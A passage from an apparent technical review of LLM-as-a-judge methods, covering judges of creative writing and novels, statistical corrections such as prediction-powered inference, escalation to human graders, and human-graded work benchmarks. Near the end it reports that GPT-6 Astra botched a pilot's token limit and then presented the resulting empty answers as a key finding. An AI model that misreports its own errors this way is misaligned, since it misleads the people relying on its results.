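The same three models applied the 14 tests as judges, and their average kappas with the experts' majority verdicts were between −0.01 and 0.04. A judge that only separated the professional stories from the AI ones would have done far better. An expert evaluation cost $20 and took about 30 minutes per story, so researchers kept looking for an automatic version. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) used an LLM to score stories against a high-quality reference story on the same tests, and reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.75.

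### Choosing between two texts

WritingPreferenceBench, the source of LongJudgeBench's creative texts, tests whether judges can recognise good writing when neither text is plainly faulty. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write texts in 51 categories, from poetry to product manuals. A screening program removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths didn't differ too much. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

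The length check was loose. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). A judge that favours long texts could therefore gain some accuracy without recognising quality.

The researchers compared LLM judges with two kinds of reward model, which are trained on preferences to score or compare texts. Scalar reward models give each text a number, while reasoning reward models write out their reasoning before choosing. The averages below come from the published results for each model.

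| Evaluator | Models | English | Chinese | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning reward models | 3 | 67.0% | 62.1% | 81.8% |

The three reasoning reward models in the paper average about 65% accuracy across both languages. The 81.8% that the abstract gives for reasoning reward models is one model's English score. The results for the four scalar models also need checking, because two of them have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably due to a copying error.

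The results of Ying and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that judging creative writing requires explicit reasoning. Two reasoning reward models of the same size scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English, so something other than reasoning must explain much of the difference. LLM judges with built-in reasoning did no better than those without it, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1%. The paper also doesn't mention swapping the order of the texts, and LongJudgeBench found strong position bias on texts from this collection.

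On English scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges chose the annotators' preferred text less than half the time, below the rate expected from guessing. The percentages imply only about 23 pairs, so this could be chance, but the judges may also share a preference that the annotators don't.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) test reasoning better in *LitBench* because they trained the same models with and without it. Their 2,480 test pairs are stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, averaging 550 words. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. To make votes a fairer measure, the researchers required a clear difference in votes and kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one.

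Among models not trained for this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge, agreeing with 73% of the votes. Small models trained on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%. Accuracy fell to 72% when the small models learned to explain their choice first, using explanations written by GPT-4.1. Poor explanations, rather than reasoning itself, may have caused the drop, but the result shows that models can judge stories well without reasoning first.

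Part of the trained models' advantage may be that they learned what Reddit users like. To test whether they had learned anything more general, Fein and colleagues had one trained model pick the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowdworkers preferred its top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The trained model's 16-point lead is small for a comparison between its best and worst picks from 64 stories, and the model would probably do worse on closer pairs.

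### Scoring one story at a time

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) had 115 people and one LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rate 200 short stories from 1 to 5. Reddit users wrote half of the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half. The judge rated each of 11 qualities in a separate call, because its scores for different qualities were too similar when it rated them all in one call.

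Splitting the judgment did not make it useful. The judge gave every AI story the full 5 points for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so it couldn't rank them on those qualities. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity. People rated the two groups about equally, at 3.27 for the AI stories and 3.16 for the human ones. For the human stories, Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

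This judge is an older model, so other judges may do better. The human ratings are also noisy because each story has only about two. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and those who chose to read in Italian saw the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the stories read more like AI writing.

Averaging LLM ratings helps with stories, as it does with other texts. According to a survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), LLM ratings agree closely with human ones when used to rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on single stories.

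### Three ways to judge a novel

With a novel, an evaluator can also split the text itself. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compared three ways to do this:

- Judge and aggregate: the judge scores each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones for context, and a program averages the scores.
- Update while reading: after each chapter, the judge revises its review and scores for the book so far.
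- Judge a summary: a model condenses the book into a plot summary, a character analysis and a few excerpts, and the judge scores those.

The researchers collected 600 novels from 2024 and early 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens, and 340,000 reader reviews from Goodreads. None of the judges had seen the books in training. On 150 test books, the researchers compared each judge's overall scores with the books' average reader ratings. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over five evaluations per book.

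| Method | Kendall's tau with reader ratings | Cost per book, five evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.06 | Not reported |
| Judge and aggregate | 0.15 | $2.77 |
| Update while reading | 0.11 | $3.33 |
| Judge a summary | 0.13 | $0.63 |

All of these correlations are weak. Without ties, a tau of 0.15 means that the judge ordered 57.5% of book pairs the same way readers did, compared with 50% for guessing. With 150 books, chance alone produces a tau of about 0.05 in either direction, so the differences between the methods are also uncertain. But updating came last of the three with all six judge models, which makes that result more credible. Yang and Jin noticed that a judge that rated the early chapters highly tended to keep its rating high even when later chapters had problems.

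Judging a summary takes the least compute because a model reads the book only once and the five evaluations then use the summary, but the summary omits most of the prose. Aggregating chapter scores uses all of the text but gives a bad ending too little weight. If 29 chapters of a mystery score 4 and the last scores 1 because the solution is impossible, the average is still 3.9.

Training on human data made a bigger difference than the choice of splitting method. The researchers trained a small model, NovelCritique, on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books. Judging from summaries, it reached a tau of 0.28, double GPT-4o's with the same method, which means it ordered about 64% of pairs correctly. As with HelloEval's fitted weights, this doesn't show that the model is a better critic in general. It may have learned which kinds of book Goodreads users rate highly, and those users mostly rate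 books they chose to read.

The untrained judges were all models from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model might now do well with the whole book at once. Having Claude Opus 5.5 read an average novel costs only about $0.48 at the prices used earlier.

### Do criteria miss what readers value?

Some researchers argue that rubrics are the wrong tool for creative work. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons. A rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while a good story may succeed in a way that nobody anticipated. And the qualities of a story depend on one another, as when a character's psychology determines whether the plot makes sense. The team behind the paper had tried a detailed, tree-shaped set of criteria and abandoned it. *QUIET* (2026) expresses the second objection as a formula. A rubric assumes that

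quality = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is the score on a criterion and w its weight. Each criterion then adds the same amount whatever the others are. Suppose surprise and plausibility each count for half. A twist that is surprising but makes no sense earns half the points, though a reader may think it worse than no twist at all.

This objection applies more to adding up separate scores than to using criteria. Chakrabarty and colleagues use a single question to test whether turns are both surprising and appropriate, so a senseless twist gets no credit. The objection about unexpected merits is harder to answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their tests favour certain literary conventions, and that a story told from a single viewpoint may do badly on the test for diverse perspectives.

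Experts can also agree without criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study in which raters agreed very closely on the creativity of teenagers' poems, stories and essays. But it also describes a 1975 experiment in which a publisher rejected a retyped copy of a National Book Award-winning novel while praising its style.

Scoring each criterion separately reveals disagreements that a total score hides. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, the reliability of the three raters' average was 0.82 for the total score but 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Someone who saw only the total would think the raters agreed on what makes an essay good. A preference between two texts, given without reasons, reveals even less. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that comparisons worked better than rubric scores in professional work, but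 notes that a comparison can't explain why one text is better and that poor rubrics may account for the gap.

So far, the evidence doesn't show that criteria make LLM judges better at choosing between creative texts. In LongJudgeBench, adding a rubric barely changed average accuracy on these texts. Judgments made without a rubric were not good either, so dropping criteria doesn't solve the problem. Criteria work well for features with a fairly definite answer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time on features such as genre, tone and whether a story was complete, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

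### Errors and differences in taste

An LLM judge that disagrees with readers may have misread the story, for example by praising a twist that isn't there, or it may have read the story correctly but applied different criteria. Better judges can reduce disagreements caused by misreading, but disagreements over criteria depend on which readers the evaluator asks.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers compared excerpts by expert writers with AI imitations. When the AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers chose the AI's 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The trained readers would therefore consider a judge that favours AI prose biased, while the general readers would see nothing unusual in it.

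Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division in 1,471 stories rated by 101 people. One group, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how the emotional tone changed. Raters also divide over nonfiction. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one LLM judge's scores for news summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings but only 0.04 with crowdworkers'. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

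Pooling groups of readers with opposing preferences can make a consistent judge look random. Suppose 70% of expert readers prefer story A and 70% of general readers prefer story B. A judge that picks A agrees with 70% of the experts and 30% of the general readers. If the groups are the same size, its overall agreement is 50%, the same as guessing.

To separate errors from taste, an evaluator needs to keep each reader's ratings and measure agreement within each group of readers. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) does part of this for emotional responses to stories. It keeps each reader's responses at seven points in a text and compares how well the model agrees with readers to how well each reader agrees with the others. If a judge agrees with the readers in every group much less than they agree with each other, it is probably making errors. If it matches one group but not another, the evaluator has to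 decide whose taste matters, and a literary magazine may choose differently from a company that sells bedtime stories.

Sometimes readers have little shared taste for an LLM judge to match. The readers with writing training agreed with one another on writing quality with a kappa of 0.41, but the general readers' kappa was only 0.08. For general readers like these, the share who prefer each story is more informative than a single quality score.

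## Combining LLM judgments with human labels at a given budget

An LLM judge that is wrong too often to replace people can still reduce how much they have to read. People label a random sample of the texts, and the evaluator uses those labels to correct totals and averages of the judge's results on the rest, such as the share of reports good enough to use. This correction can't show which of the judge's individual verdicts are wrong.

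### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's sensitivity (q₁) is the share of good reports that it accepts, and its specificity (q₀) is the share of bad reports that it rejects. If a share θ of all reports is good, the judge's pass rate p consists of the good reports it accepts and the bad ones it lets through:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

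Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 reports and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate of good reports is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. At that rate, about 714 reports are good and 286 are bad. The judge would accept about 643 of the good reports and 57 of the bad ones, which adds up to the observed 700.

The correction is small here only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If 30% of the reports were good, the same judge would accept 41%, and if 95% were good, it would accept 86.5%. The judge's errors also shrink the differences between systems, so a real difference of 10 points is measured as 7.

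*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines this 1978 formula with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The correction also removed most of the bias when GPT-4.1-mini judged comparisons between chatbots, but the intervals for the chatbots' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate two good models.

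The error rates used in the correction must also match the judge's error rates on the system under test. Suppose 70% of system A's reports are good and 66% of system B's, but B writes so smoothly that the judge rejects only 60% of its bad reports, compared with 80% of A's. The judge then accepts 69% of A's reports and 73% of B's. Correcting both figures with the error rates for A gives 70% for A and 76% for B, which widens B's false lead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify using one set of labels for several models, and warns that a modest remaining bias can create a false winner when two models are nearly tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of texts.

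### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects an average without using error rates, so it also works for marks out of 10. The evaluator takes the judge's average on the unlabelled texts and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones. With N unlabelled and n labelled texts:

estimate = judge's mean on the N texts + mean of (human − judge) on the n texts

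Suppose an LLM judge gives 900 unlabelled reports an average score of 7.4. On 100 labelled reports, the judge's average is 7.3 and the experts' is 6.6. The judge therefore scores 0.7 too high on average, so the estimated expert average is 7.4 − 0.7 = 6.7.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

Var = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

Judging more reports shrinks only the first part. The second depends on the number of human labels and on how closely the judge follows them. With a poor judge, Var(human − judge) can exceed Var(human), and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and average the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

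estimate = human mean on the n texts + λ × (judge's mean on the N texts − judge's mean on the n texts)

The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample happened to be better or worse than the rest. With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If N is very large and λ has its best value, the variance is

Var = Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Each label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without a judge.

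| Correlation ρ | Value of each human label |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |

The formula also gives the gain from splitting the evaluation. In the legal test described earlier, DeCE's criteria raised the correlation with experts' completeness ratings from 0.56 to 0.80, which would raise the value of a label from 1.46 to 2.78. The gain for any one system would probably be smaller, because that test pooled answers from five models.

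The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 has a ρ of 0.69 when 71% of reports are good. Suppose experts label a random 200 of 1,000 reports. The labels alone give the pass rate with a 95% margin of error of 6.3 percentage points, and PPI narrows this to 4.9. The correction by error rates widens it to about 8 because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence of the pass rate. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough for their correction to beat the labels alone. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

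Their method is better when the labels come from a different set of texts than the one being evaluated. Suppose the 200 labelled reports came from an older system, and only half of them were good. The judge would have accepted 55% of the 200, which is 5 points too many. PPI in its original form would subtract those 5 points from the new system's 70% and get 65%, while correcting with the judge's error rates would still give 71%. The error rates carry over only if the judge accepts good reports at the same rate for both systems, and bad reports at the same rate for both. When the evaluator can label a random sample of the new system's reports, PPI is the better choice.

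LLM judgments can also be corrected without human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) compares several imperfect labels for the same item and infers how often each is wrong. The method assumes that the labels' errors are independent after accounting for features such as the item's difficulty. That assumption is risky here because LLM judges often share errors, and the paper recommends methods such as PPI when the assumption is doubtful and human labels are available.

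### Why the saving is often at most twofold

Large savings require a high ρ. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no scores, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. Even an unlimited number of free verdicts can then only double the value of each human label. They also proved that no other unbiased method can beat PPI when people label a random sample and the method uses only the scores.

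For example, say a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge misjudges 10 of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 correct ones. Half its rejections are then mistaken, but each human label counts for as much as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, each label counts for 1.25. If it accepts every answer, it is still right 90% of the time but doesn't make the labels any more informative.

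High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful, and a judge can be heavily biased despite it. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can overrate one model by up to 15 points and underrate another by as much, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the models are more than 30 points apart.

The measured savings were mostly below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of 2024 to judge answers to multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 to judge chat answers. The best possible value of a label was below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give its confidence as a probability helped, but the value was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In earlier studies of PPI, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

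The limit rises above two when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to four. A judge given the Harwick council's records, which the writer of the reply didn't have, might be that accurate. This is a reason to pay for references and good criteria, since a stronger judge may not exist when the model under test is the newest. A specialised judge or a better choice of which texts to label can also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that sampling separately from different groups of texts rarely gained more than a factor of two for frontier models.

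*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) saves labels by testing only whether an updated model is worse than the old one. Cases where both versions give the same output can't affect the result, so people label only the cases where the outputs differ. This would save few labels when comparing two versions of a report writer, because they will almost never produce identical reports, but it suits an evaluator who wants to replace the LLM judge. If the old and new judges give the same verdict on 90% of reports, only labels on the other 10% can show which judge is more accurate.

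### Testing whether an LLM can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a test of whether an LLM can replace one of several human annotators. The test needs only a modest number of labelled examples.

Suppose three experts rate the same 100 reports. For each report, the evaluator checks whether expert A's rating or the LLM's is closer to the other two experts' ratings. A tie counts for both. If A is at least as close on 75 reports and the LLM on 70, the LLM trails by 5 points. Because the LLM is cheaper, the evaluator accepts a deficit up to a margin chosen beforehand, such as 20 points. A statistical test then checks whether the deficit is smaller than the margin by more than chance would likely explain. The evaluator repeats this for experts B and C, and the LLM passes overall if it passes the test against at least half of the three experts.

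In experiments on ten datasets, six LLMs could replace people in some cases but not others, and the prompt affected the results. The original test also requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items were often enough, and LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task. Neither test would work on the 80 pairs in *CompareDR*, which have only one human verdict each.

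An LLM passes more easily when the annotators agree poorly, because an annotator whose labels are far from the others' is easy to match. An LLM that passes can still be biased, for example if it marks every report slightly too high, so an evaluator who needs an accurate average should correct its scores even after it passes.

### Sending unsure cases to a stronger judge or a person

When each report needs a correct verdict, the evaluator can use escalation, in which a cheap judge decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a stronger judge or a person. The fact-checking program EAVer saves searches in a similar way.

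How much human work escalation saves depends on whether the judge's uncertain verdicts are the ones likely to be wrong. One sign of uncertainty is a verdict that changes when the evaluator swaps the order of the two texts. Under this rule, people would have to settle 62% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pairs in the LongJudgeBench results for creative writing. If their verdicts count as correct and the judge is right on 72% of the remaining pairs, the combined accuracy is 89% (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.72), and people do 38% less work. The same rule would send people only 11% of Kimi-K2.6's pairs, but accuracy would be just 62%, because Kimi's consistent verdicts are often wrong. Before relying on escalation, an evaluator should have people check a sample of the confident verdicts too.

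*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested ways to find the best items in a set through pairwise comparisons. Correcting a cheap judge's bias usually cost less than using a frontier judge to find the same share of the best items, but the frontier judge found all of them for about $0.42. With a Llama model as the judge, choosing better comparisons raised the share found only from 0.50 to 0.51 when the bias remained.

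Cases sent to humans because the LLM judge is uncertain aren't a random sample, so their labels can't be used to correct an average in the usual way. Dropping these cases can also bias a comparison, because the judge may be uncertain more often about one system's reports than another's. *Pay Only for Disagreement* lets the judge's uncertainty set each case's probability of getting a human label, provided that every probability is above zero and cases are chosen before anyone sees their labels. Each label is then weighted by the inverse of that probability. The result remains valid even if the judge is poor, though some labels may be wasted.

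For estimating an average, it works best to label the reports the judge is unsure about moderately more often than the others. Suppose the judge in the example makes 129 errors in 1,000 reports, 80 of them among 200 reports it is unsure about. An evaluator with 200 labels could label 80% of the unsure reports and 5% of the others. This would find most of the errors, but each confident report in the sample would represent 20 reports, so the random error of the corrected average would be about a third higher than with a simple random sample. Labelling 39% of the unsure reports and 15% of the others would instead make the random error about 12% lower than with a simple random sample.

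### One budget, three plans

Suppose a developer has 1,000 reports of 9,000 tokens each and wants to know how often the system writes an acceptable one. An expert needs half an hour per report at the $60 an hour used earlier, or $30. A single verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.05. If the judge has the error rates used above and the true rate is 71.4%, the three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Cost | Expected estimate | 95% range |
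|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label all 1,000 reports | $30,000 | 71.4% | ±2.8 points |
| Judge only | $50 | 70.0% | ±2.8 points, ignoring bias |
| Judge on all 1,000, experts on a random 200 | $6,050 | 71.4% | ±4.9 points |

Without human labels, the developer can't know that the judge's bias is only 1.4 points, so the judge-only plan is riskier than it looks. If 40% of the reports were acceptable, the same judge would accept 48%, and the narrow range around 48% would exclude the true rate.

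Without the judge, experts would need to read 323 reports, for $9,690, to match the combined plan's range of ±4.9 points, so the $50 spent on the judge replaces about 123 expert labels. Having the system write another 9,000 reports and the judge assess them would narrow the range only to ±4.6 points, and the verdicts alone would cost $450. The combined plan also leaves the judge's verdicts on 800 reports uncorrected, and about 100 of them are wrong, so a developer who wants to send each report to a customer needs escalation or a full expert review.

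With the same budget, splitting the evaluation is worthwhile if it raises the correlation with experts enough to make up for having fewer expert labels. Using the five criteria from the Harwick example would cost $370, including the expert's time to write them, leaving money for 189 labels instead of 200. To break even, the criteria would have to raise the correlation from 0.69 to about 0.72. Checking every claim would cost $2,140 and leave money for 130 labels, so the correlation would have to reach about 0.83. The claim score doesn't need to be pass or fail, since λ adjusts for a different scale. Using a few criteria is therefore much safer here than checking every claim, unless factual errors are what make reports unacceptable.

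### Work that people still grade

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

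A low success rate makes automatic grading difficult. If 2.5% of projects are acceptable, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would accept 22% of them, and about 90% of those acceptances would be mistakes. PPI could correct the average, but the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels would be so low that adding the judge would increase the effective number of human labels by only 8%. The same judge would become more useful as agents improve and the success rate rises from this low level.

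OpenAI's GDPval (2025) also has professionals compare AI work with a human expert's, on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (71%), but it would save few human labels. If each side won half of the comparisons and there were no ties, 66% agreement would mean a ρ of 0.32, and each human label would be worth only 1.11 labels used without the grader.

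Human grading is expensive and also hard to repeat. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts grade AI answers to European executives' decision problems. The paper warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. New evaluators could regrade some of the old answers to measure the difference, but this would add to the cost.

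The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the first round gave six models 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. It counts a 65% score as a failed task because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models. A rubric item on whether the report states its findings clearly would not have detected this error.

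*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Part of the gap may be chance, because on 11 equally weighted tasks, 17 points amounts to about two tasks that one model does perfectly and the other fails completely. But a developer choosing a model for this kind of work would not have learned of the gap from the index.
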